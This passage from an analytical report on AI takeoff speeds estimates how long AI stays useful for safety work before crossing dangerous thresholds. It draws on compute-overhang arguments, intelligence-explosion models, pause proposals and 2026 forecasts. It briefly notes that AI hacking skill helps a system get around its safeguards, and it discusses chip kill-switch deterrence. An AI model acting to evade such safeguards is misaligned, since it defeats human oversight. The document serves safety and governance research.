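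The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Fitting six years of software progress into one requires software to improve six times faster than before, and about 60% of the runs start at least that fast. Some of these later slow down too much, while some slower runs accelerate enough to catch up. Acceleration matters far more for the four-month results. Three years of progress in four months requires an 18-fold speed-up, and only about a fifth of the runs start that fast. Ten years in four months requires a 60-fold speed-up, and no run starts that fast.

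Davidson and Houlden say that at most one significant figure of their results should be taken seriously. Their simulation starts from a 900-fold increase in research labor, whereas the window in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap opens when AI triples research labor. The simulation's results may therefore describe the last part of the window or the time after it has closed. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual approach to full automation, in which weaker AI systems find some of the easy improvements first, and reached similar overall conclusions.

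### Whether better research taste is enough

The AI Futures Project builds its forecasting model around research taste. Once AI does all the coding, a company can prepare experiments faster than its chips can run them, so speeding up coding further adds little. Better taste still helps because the company learns more from each experiment. The forecasters therefore ask whether improvements in taste alone could keep progress accelerating, which would happen if taste improved fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

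In the model's median case, each doubling of AI progress takes 20% longer than the last, so b, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, is 1.2. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the model's runs, and in 17% b is below 0.7, meaning each doubling takes less than 70% as long as the last.

To see how these ratios affect the window, suppose the first doubling takes two months and the thresholds are ten doublings apart.

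| Doubling ratio (b) | First five doublings | Last five doublings | Length of window | Gain from two more doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.5 months | 0.9 months | 6.5 months | 0.1 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 10 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 15 months | 37 months | 52 months | 27 months |

The two months and the ten doublings are assumptions, and b may not stay constant. The example also leaves out growth in computing power, which would shorten the window. Even so, changing b alone moves the window from half a year to more than four years.

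The last column shows how much time developers would gain from safeguards that raised the closing threshold by two doublings. They would gain more than two years if progress is slowing, but only about three days if b is 0.7, because by then each doubling takes less than three days. Under the same assumptions, making AI useful for safety work one doubling earlier would add almost three months. When progress accelerates, developers can gain much more time by opening the window earlier than by closing it later.

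Davidson and Houlden's ranges allow less acceleration than this. Even the inputs most favorable to acceleration give a b of about 0.74 at the start. The comparison is approximate because they count doublings of software efficiency, while the AI Futures Project counts doublings of overall AI progress.

### Whether labor can replace computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether plentiful labor can make up for scarce computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how readily one input replaces another. The condition for an explosion depends on it:

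| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1: labor can replace computing power | r is greater than 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labor's share of research spending is greater than 1 |
| Below 1: research needs both | Improvements get easier to find as software gets better |

For example, if labor made up half of research spending and the elasticity were exactly 1, r would have to exceed 2. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

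One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over these years. If the companies responded by shifting heavily toward computing power, that suggests they could readily replace labor with computing power, and therefore also computing power with labor. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

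Their second version counts experiments at close to the size of the company's largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Each of these experiments needs more computing power as models grow. The estimate from this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor can't replace these experiments at all.

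So the same companies and years give opposite answers, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to assume that every company's computing power for research was always a third of what it used for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may use different definitions of research, but they show how little outsiders know about how companies divide their computing power.

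Forethought offers several replies to the objection. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labor could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear. It could also turn to work that needs few chips, such as building better tools around a finished model.

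Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed per experiment only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test each idea at the full scale of the latest model, each experiment needs as many chips as before, because the company uses the efficiency gain to make that model better. If researchers can instead learn what they need from models a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, but Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed gain of this kind does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments, which is close to the improvement in research taste that the AI Futures Project models.

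A fixed supply of chips could also limit the gains from better algorithms. According to work that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, past improvements in algorithms have helped mainly in large training runs. In an extreme case, AI systems would stop improving once new algorithms needed more computing power than was available, even if the loop kept producing better algorithms.

An experiment inside an AI company could help measure how much labor and computing power each speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of both and comparing their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

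### Training time and tasks that resist automation

Training runs for leading models can take three months or more. If each generation needed a new three-month run, a company could produce only four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked. But the company can also improve a model after the main training run, which takes less time, and use more efficient software to shorten the runs. In an example from Forethought, a company with two-month runs makes training 30 times more efficient. It cuts the run to a third of its length and uses the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

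Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion without preventing it. Chan and colleagues are less sure how far workarounds can limit the delay. Even a delay matters, since three extra months would lengthen a six-month window by half.

The equations so far cover only the case where AI does all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) covers the case where people still do some of it. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and has no more AI labor than before. Progress accelerates only if the returns to both are above 1.

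With the figures Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labor on half of the tasks would make research output at most about six times what people could produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. A few tasks that only people can do therefore don't rule out an explosion, as long as their share keeps shrinking fast enough. The result depends on how well progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others, and Chan and colleagues point out that data on this are lacking.

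AI might also be able to improve only some parts of AI software. Suppose two steps in training use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. The total falls by only about half, and the other step limits any further gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to produce "growth spurts" that begin quickly and then stall. Even a spurt that falls short of runaway progress could carry AI past the closing threshold.

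### The strength of the loop in 2026

AI systems were doing much more of the work at AI companies by 2026. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. This share doesn't measure how much AI sped up research. If 26% were the share of tasks automated in Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labor on those tasks would only slightly more than double research output. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest of the work, or smaller, because Anthropic does not have unlimited chips.

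There is also some evidence that models' research taste is improving. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. But the comparison covered individual decisions within a project. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on entire projects, the agents gave up good ideas after weak tests.

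Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and ask how much each extra point must raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- **Returns to research.** Algorithms became about three times more efficient each year, and research inputs also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
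- **Effect of capability on research.** This is the unknown, the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability.** They estimate this at about 6.5, from the relation between computing power and scores on the index.

The product must be greater than 1, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

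To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a doubling, the top of that range, would be only about 4% per point.

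However, the loop has probably become stronger since early 2025, which can't be seen from an average. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last ten points, it would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But inputs may now be growing much faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

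The newest estimate, which Tadepalli published in late October 2026, is almost exactly at the line between progress that eventually accelerates and progress that doesn't, with acceleration in 49% of the simulations. The estimated returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). This is compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues because they ask whether the loop already sustains itself, while Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually lead to that point.

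The rate of efficiency progress affects Tadepalli's result most. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates lead to an explosion, but 85% of those with the fastest fifth do. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements from AI companies could change the forecast substantially. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. If labor can't replace experiments, the probability of an explosion is below 49%.

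These estimates don't show which abilities would improve fastest. Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration is more likely in work with quick and reliable tests, such as software development and mathematics, than across all abilities. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But such uneven acceleration could also close the window before AI became much help with the hardest safety work. Skill at hacking helps a system get around its safeguards, while much of safety research depends on judgments that have no quick test.

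## How overhangs shorten the window

The feedback loop in the last section runs on a fixed stock of chips, but the size of that stock when the loop starts also matters. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, usually computing power, that lets capability jump once something puts them to use. A company that already owns more computing power than it needs can skip the years it would otherwise spend acquiring that power. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which became a household name quickly because computers and modems were already common in homes and offices when it appeared.

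In AI, people use the word "overhang" for three situations. Researchers may find a training method that needs far fewer chips than their company has. A company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run a great many copies of it. And chips can pile up during a pause, when developers aren't allowed to train larger models.

### Chips waiting for a better method

People learn with far less computation than AI systems do, so a much better training method may exist. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden consider a case where the first AI able to do all of AI research takes 10^28 operations to train. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning.

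A method that closed this whole gap would need 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that a customer could do this by renting hundreds or a few thousand cloud chips for weeks or months, at a cost of up to tens of millions of dollars. A company with a cluster built for the older method would have 10,000 times as much computing power as the new method needed.

If the new method kept improving with scale, the company could use all of that power in its next training run. A 10,000-fold increase is about 13 doublings, and even the wide windows in the first section's table spanned only eight. The company could train a system too weak to help and then, one run later, one too dangerous to use. That could happen only if the whole gain arrived at once. If efficiency improved in many small steps, developers would use each gain as it came, and there would never be much of an overhang.

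The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes believes the overhang is already very large. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), he argues that current chips are far more than enough for anyone who knows how to build AGI. He therefore doesn't expect better or more plentiful chips to speed up the final stage much, though he admits that this view is controversial. His view is plausible if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. If AGI instead comes from larger versions of today's models, developers will probably need most of their chips to build it, which would leave a much smaller overhang.

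### Copies of a trained model

The second kind of overhang doesn't depend on a discovery. Two common rules of thumb are enough to estimate it. Training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on D tokens (the fragments of words that it reads and writes) takes about 6ND operations. Generating one token takes about 2N. The operations that trained the model could therefore generate

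6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs more chips to train and proportionally more to run.

Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same chips can generate 90 trillion tokens, or 1 trillion a day. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4.32 million a day, so the chips can run about 230,000 copies at once. Training the model in 45 days would have required twice as many chips, which could then run twice as many copies.

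The estimate leaves out several factors that would lower the number of copies. Chips usually reach a smaller share of their top speed when generating text than when training a model. Copies doing research also have to read a great deal, and long documents increase the computation needed for each token. Other omissions would raise the number, since the company probably owns many more chips than it used for this one run, and 6ND doesn't count the computing power used for training after the main run. The estimate also doesn't measure how good the copies are, though a copy running nonstop would work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.

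The most important omission is the computing power that experiments need. A company that used its whole cluster to run 230,000 AI researchers would have no chips left to test their ideas.

Even so, the research labor available to the company would jump within days of the end of training. What this does to the window depends on how the company divides the copies between safety and capabilities. In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, doubling the labor makes progress about 23% faster. Suppose this holds throughout, and the window would last eight months with every copy working on capabilities:

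| Copies on capabilities | Copies on safety | Pace of capabilities progress | Length of window | Safety work done by copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230,000 | 0 | 100% | 8 months | None |
| 115,000 | 115,000 | 81% | 9.8 months | 94,000 copy-years |
| 23,000 | 207,000 | 50% | 16 months | 275,000 copy-years |

Moving half the copies to safety slows the company by about a fifth, which adds less than two months to the window. The company would have to move nine-tenths of them to double the window's length. But moving half already provides a huge amount of safety labor. The division of copies therefore affects the amount of safety work much more than the length of the window, unless that work leads to better safeguards that raise the closing threshold.

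A government could also limit the total computing power used for research. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggests, among other measures, requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development. This would restrict both kinds of research. It would also leave a visible overhang, since a company could move the chips that serve customers to research as soon as the rule lapsed or the company decided to break it.

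### Chips that pile up during a pause

Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips. If usable computing power grows 2.6 times a year, companies will have about 6.8 times as much when the freeze ends (2.6²), and they can use all of it at once. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's computing power was growing more slowly, about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, companies would have about 4.8 times as much.

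Such a freeze can lengthen or shorten the window, depending on when it starts. In the first section's slowest example, the thresholds are eight doublings apart and each doubling takes four months, so the window lasts 32 months. A 6.8-fold jump in computing power covers about 2.8 of those doublings, and the remaining 5.2 take 21 months. This assumes that software stands still during the freeze.

If the freeze starts just after the window opens, developers have useful AI systems for the 24 months of the freeze and another 21 months after the jump, so the window lasts 45 months instead of 32. If the freeze starts just before the window opens, AI doesn't help much during those 24 months. The jump then skips more than a third of the window, which lasts only 21 months. The early freeze still gives people two more years to prepare, but it shortens the period when AI can do a large part of the work.

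The pile-up might be smaller than this. Epoch AI expects investors to fund computing power in stages, checking the returns on each stage before funding the next. A freeze would keep larger models off the market, so investors would see less evidence that more chips were worth buying. But companies could still earn money by serving existing models to more customers, which would require more chips.

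### The "dry tinder" dispute

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* involves a much larger overhang. The American and Chinese governments pause software progress around 2030, on the brink of an intelligence explosion, while companies keep adding computing power. Davidson criticizes this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, comparing it to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with structures made of dry tinder.

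In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson combines these figures:

| Year the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
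|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times faster | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times faster | A day or less |

By the same rule, the 6.8-fold buildup from a two-year freeze would make the explosion nearly four times faster, shortening it from a year to about three months.

Unused software would pile up as well. Companies in the scenario are allowed to study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. Over the 2030s, more countries and companies would become able to do this, and each would have a reason to move first if it suspected another was about to.

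A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that computing power can't compress a year into a day. If researchers have to wait a week to see how an attempt went, more chips won't bring the result sooner. This is a strong objection to the figure for 2040. If only 5% of the original year is waiting that chips can't shorten, the explosion would last at least 18 days. But an 18-day explosion would still be about 20 times faster than a year-long one, and a government that needed a month to respond would be too late whether the explosion took one day or 18.

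How much the extra chips matter also depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 was already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a chip shortage would have prevented any explosion in 2030 and the risk of extinction was 10%, the extra chips could create a danger that would not have existed without the deal.

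A deal that broke down in 2033 would still have given people three years with useful AI systems, more calendar time than the year-long explosion it replaced. But they would lose time with the more capable systems that come after the pause, when a month of AI labor is most valuable. They would also lose the chance to notice that something was going wrong and stop.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, companies would race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. His team proposes making the new chips easy to destroy, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in one such as Canada, so each could destroy the other's data centers without attacking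 its territory. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted messages allowing them to run.

The plan also limits the number of chips. Countries would use a cap-and-trade system for computing power to keep economic growth to at most one doubling a year. Davidson quotes figures from the plan in which the stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. The stock would be about 600 times as large as in 2030 by the time its growth slows in 2034.

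Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction would work. A country might need days to detect a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its models and algorithms to a safe place. Destroying the data centers could also take too long if the violator had prepared to defend them. With more than two powers, each would have to rely on others for protection. The United States might need China to destroy European data centers, for example, but China might decide to work with Europe instead.

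Davidson is most concerned that a government with the power to destroy the chips would decide against it. As in nuclear deterrence, the expectation of retaliation would discourage China from destroying American data centers after an American violation, because the United States would then destroy China's. The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. It would have about half as much computing power as the United States under the deal, but only a tenth as much if both sides had to fall back on the chips they kept in storage. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, which would prevent hesitation but leave humans no chance to correct a false alarm.

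As an alternative, Davidson proposes stopping hardware growth and letting software improve slowly, which would leave no new chips to destroy. He sees two main drawbacks. Companies with plenty of computing power can use large models that reason in readable text, but better software may lead them to use smaller models that reason in a form people can't read. A secret project could also steal new software more easily than new hardware. He still leans toward starting with software, partly because governments could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but would find it very hard to remove chips that companies already relied on.

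Davidson's proposal would prevent chips from piling up in the 2030s but leave those that already existed in 2030. If Byrnes is right, those chips would be more than enough for a fast takeoff, and slow progress in software could eventually produce an algorithm that uses them to start one. The proposal works better if AGI requires most of the world's computing power, because a cap on chips would then limit what anyone could do with a new algorithm.

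### Whether building sooner leaves less of an overhang

Some people see overhangs as a reason to build powerful AI early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that shorter timelines probably lead to a slower takeoff because there is less of a compute overhang. The reasoning is that chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, so if AGI arrives late, developers can scale it up immediately. If it arrives while chips are still scarce, they can improve it only as fast as the supply of chips grows.

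Byrnes thinks this argument depends on guessing which shortages will hold back progress and in what order. A better understanding of the brain, for example, might speed up the last stage of AI development, or it might start that stage earlier and use up the overhang. He also emphasizes that alignment researchers can do useful work now and continue during the last stage, so bringing that stage forward by several years would lose several years of their work.

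A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives a different reason to hurry, based on who will own the copies. When the comment was written, perhaps three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, focused largely on safety. If AI had started to automate research then, about a third of that research might have gone to safety. If two more large companies and three startups caught up first, the share might fall to an eighth. These are rough guesses, but the table of copies above suggests that such a drop would greatly reduce the amount of safety work.

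The growth in computing power since 2023 gives little support to the claim that building AI sooner leaves less of an overhang. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. AI progress probably caused much of this growth, because companies and investors bought chips in response to what the new models could do. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that current language models will start an intelligence explosion soon, but thinks they are attracting the money that buys the chips that would make an explosion more dangerous.

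Chips would also have improved without the AI boom, and we can't know by how much. The argument is right that an industry that keeps training larger models doesn't build up the kind of reserve that a pause creates. But the boom has increased the number of chips that a better method could run on. Someone who found such a method in 2026 would have had far more computing power to use it with than someone who found it in 2023.

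### If computing power grows more slowly

The pile-ups above assume that the supply of chips keeps growing fast. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that it will soon slow down, because larger projects take longer to build:

| What the company has to do | Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
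| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between the plan and the finished product. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025. On the earlier trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI, allowing for longer construction times, estimates around 2035. The later date implies that computing power would grow by an average factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, there would be 2.3 times as much computing power after a two-year freeze as before it, instead of 6.8 times.

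Companies can sometimes build data centers much faster than usual. The AI company xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can also keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by taking chips from other uses, and automation might eventually shorten construction times.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how such a slowdown would affect capabilities. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given rate of success. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve according to the equation in the last section, except that computing power for experiments takes the place of research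 labor. With steady growth, this gives

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power

If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of computing power still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

Under the model, the time horizon should follow a power law in training compute within a family of models trained in the same way. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a reasonably good fit over about four orders of magnitude. The gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models. If that effect is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays than in their main forecast.

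Under the model, if spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Week-long tasks at a 50% rate would be delayed by only two years, because AI would reach them before most of the slowdown. The interval between week-long and month-long tasks at the 50% rate would therefore grow by about two years. The window would lengthen by the same amount if it opened when AI could do roughly week-long tasks and closed when AI could do roughly month-long ones.

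These dates are based on data up to 2025, when the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that growth seemed to have sped up since then, though it was hard to tell because the best models had become too capable for METR's tests to measure well. A faster trend would make all the dates earlier.

The model also assumes that extra labor can't replace experiments, which rules out a software-only explosion. Whitfill and colleagues say the model would apply only until such an explosion began. A slower build-up of chips would still help after that. The AI Futures Project estimates that an explosion with half as many chips would take about 1.6 times as long.

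## Forecasts of how long the window will last

The main takeoff forecasts give the time from one milestone to another, such as from AI that can do all the coding at an AI company to superintelligence. These milestones are only proxies for the window's thresholds, so we have to convert each forecast to get a window length.

### Davidson's model and its revision

Davidson's best guess, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, is that training AI able to do all of the economy's cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (about 13 doublings) as training AI able to do 20% of them. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

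He then estimated in steps how long AI would take to cross this distance. If people keep investing more in chips and research, and AI doesn't help, effective compute grows about threefold a year and the crossing takes eight years. Modeling investment more carefully lengthens the estimate to 12 years. Assuming that AI does a growing share of the research shortens it to five.

Davidson then ran the model many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, and the median crossing took about three years. It came out shorter partly because the gap can't be large if AI that does every task is easy to train, and partly because AI may automate its own research more easily than the rest of the economy. The crossing took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

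Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do every cognitive task. Such AI would increase the effort going into software more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

Chips and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Futures Model* that, with newer data, his model predicts full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of around 2040. One 2025 revision changed two inputs. It raised the annual growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold. It also cut the effective compute needed for full automation by a factor of about 5,000, because AI systems from late 2024 could perhaps already do 2.5% of AI research tasks.

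The revision defines "crunch time" as the period in which AI goes from automating 20% of AI research to all of it, and estimates that people would have one to five years to act during it. At a growth rate of 12-fold a year, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in a little under four years even without help from AI, which is half the time Davidson first calculated.

Progress over those years would be very uneven. In the revision's central scenario, it barely speeds up until AI does more than 80% of the research. Effective compute then grows about ten-billion-fold in two years, or about ten tenfold increases, and about three-quarters of those increases come in the year after full automation. People who judged the remaining time by the pace of the first few years would greatly overestimate it.

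### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

Davidson measures progress by the share of tasks that AI can do. Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project instead track two skills that AI research needs, coding and research taste. Their model has three stages.

The first ends with an Automated Coder (AC). The forecasters estimated when an AC will arrive by extending METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and guessing what length an AC would have to manage. They also allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling in task length is easier than the last.

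The second stage runs from an AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). It is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, AI already has good taste when the stage begins, and that taste improves quickly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labor speeds up research only about 15-fold in the model.

In the third stage, AI does all of the research and improves until it reaches superintelligence (ASI). In some simulations, AI gets through this stage in months. In others, the feedback loop dies out, and the company needs more chips to make further progress.

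In December 2025, Lifland published probabilities for the length of the whole interval from AC to ASI. With his inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that the interval would last less than a year and a 43% chance that it would last less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Another reason was that AI companies might move to research that needs fewer experiments.

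This adjustment lowers the median considerably. Fewer than half of the model's runs finish within three years, so its median is longer than that, whereas Lifland told AXRP that his own median is two years. He put his 80th percentile at ten years or a bit more. Anyone who takes a figure of one or two years from such a forecast is therefore relying partly on his judgment about factories and robots, which the model does not include.

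### Why takeoff became slower than in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project had earlier published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. The model behind it, the project's *Takeoff Forecast*, divides this period into steps between milestones. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI and how much faster AI would make the work. For example, a step that would take people three years takes about seven months if AI makes research five times faster.

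The doubling ratio was about 0.7 in the earlier model and is 1.2 in the new model's median case. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute most of the change to a lower estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. They based the new estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on other measures. It uses more evidence than the old one, but research taste might not improve at the same pace as those other skills.

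The new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median. It also gives a lower probability to extremely slow takeoffs. The old model held the number of chips fixed, so if the software loop failed, AI could stay short of superintelligence for a very long time. In the new model, the number of chips keeps growing, which can eventually bring AI to superintelligence even if the software loop fails.

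The forecasters also corrected a mistake that affects the early part of the window. Their previous forecast of when AI would automate coding assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though improvements get harder to find. This correction and other changes reduced the estimated effect of AI labor before coding is fully automated, which delayed the predicted date of full automation by about two years. The reduction also implies a more gradual approach to full automation, with more time in which AI is useful but can't yet replace coders.

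### The 2026 updates

The first update moved the forecast start of takeoff earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median date for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

The forecasting model used to assume that a company benefits from better software immediately. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time needed to train a new AI model with that software, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. A forthcoming test of research taste led Lifland to slightly raise his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how much good taste is worth, which points towards faster takeoff.

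Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, adjusted his simulations of the time from an AC to AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months, because AI research may have delays that nobody has thought to model. He also capped many of the slow runs at two, five or ten years, since automated chip production would probably shorten a very long takeoff.

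The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They therefore estimate how much time people would have if no one acted to extend it. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by late November 2026.

### Why the dates cannot simply be subtracted

Kokotajlo's median for an AC was mid-2028 in April, and in July he told 80,000 Hours that his median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't intervene. The gaps between these dates suggest half a year for the second stage and between one and two years for the third, but this may not be a reliable way to estimate the length of takeoff.

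But the difference between two medians can be far from the median difference. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

| | AC arrives | ASI arrives | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| Second future | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Third future | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |

The median date is 2030 for AC and 2033 for ASI, but the median takeoff lasts one year. Lifland's forecasts show the same effect. He told AXRP that his median dates for an AC and for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything are about three years apart, but his median for the interval is only about 1.25 years. Planning based on the difference between the dates would therefore assume more than twice as much time as his median interval.

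### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, some of which strongly affect its forecasts. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that one of them could move the arrival of an AC from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether successive doublings in the length of tasks AI can do get easier. As a check, he published a model with only eight parameters in February 2026, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

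Kwa's model follows a single quantity, the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and AI finishes its share so quickly that it never holds them up. Research labor then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automation never reaches 100% in the model, and each further gain takes more effective compute. Even on these deliberately cautious assumptions, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

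The model also gives a rough idea of the window's length, though Kwa didn't design it for that purpose. The following dates come from solving his equations with every input at the middle of its range:

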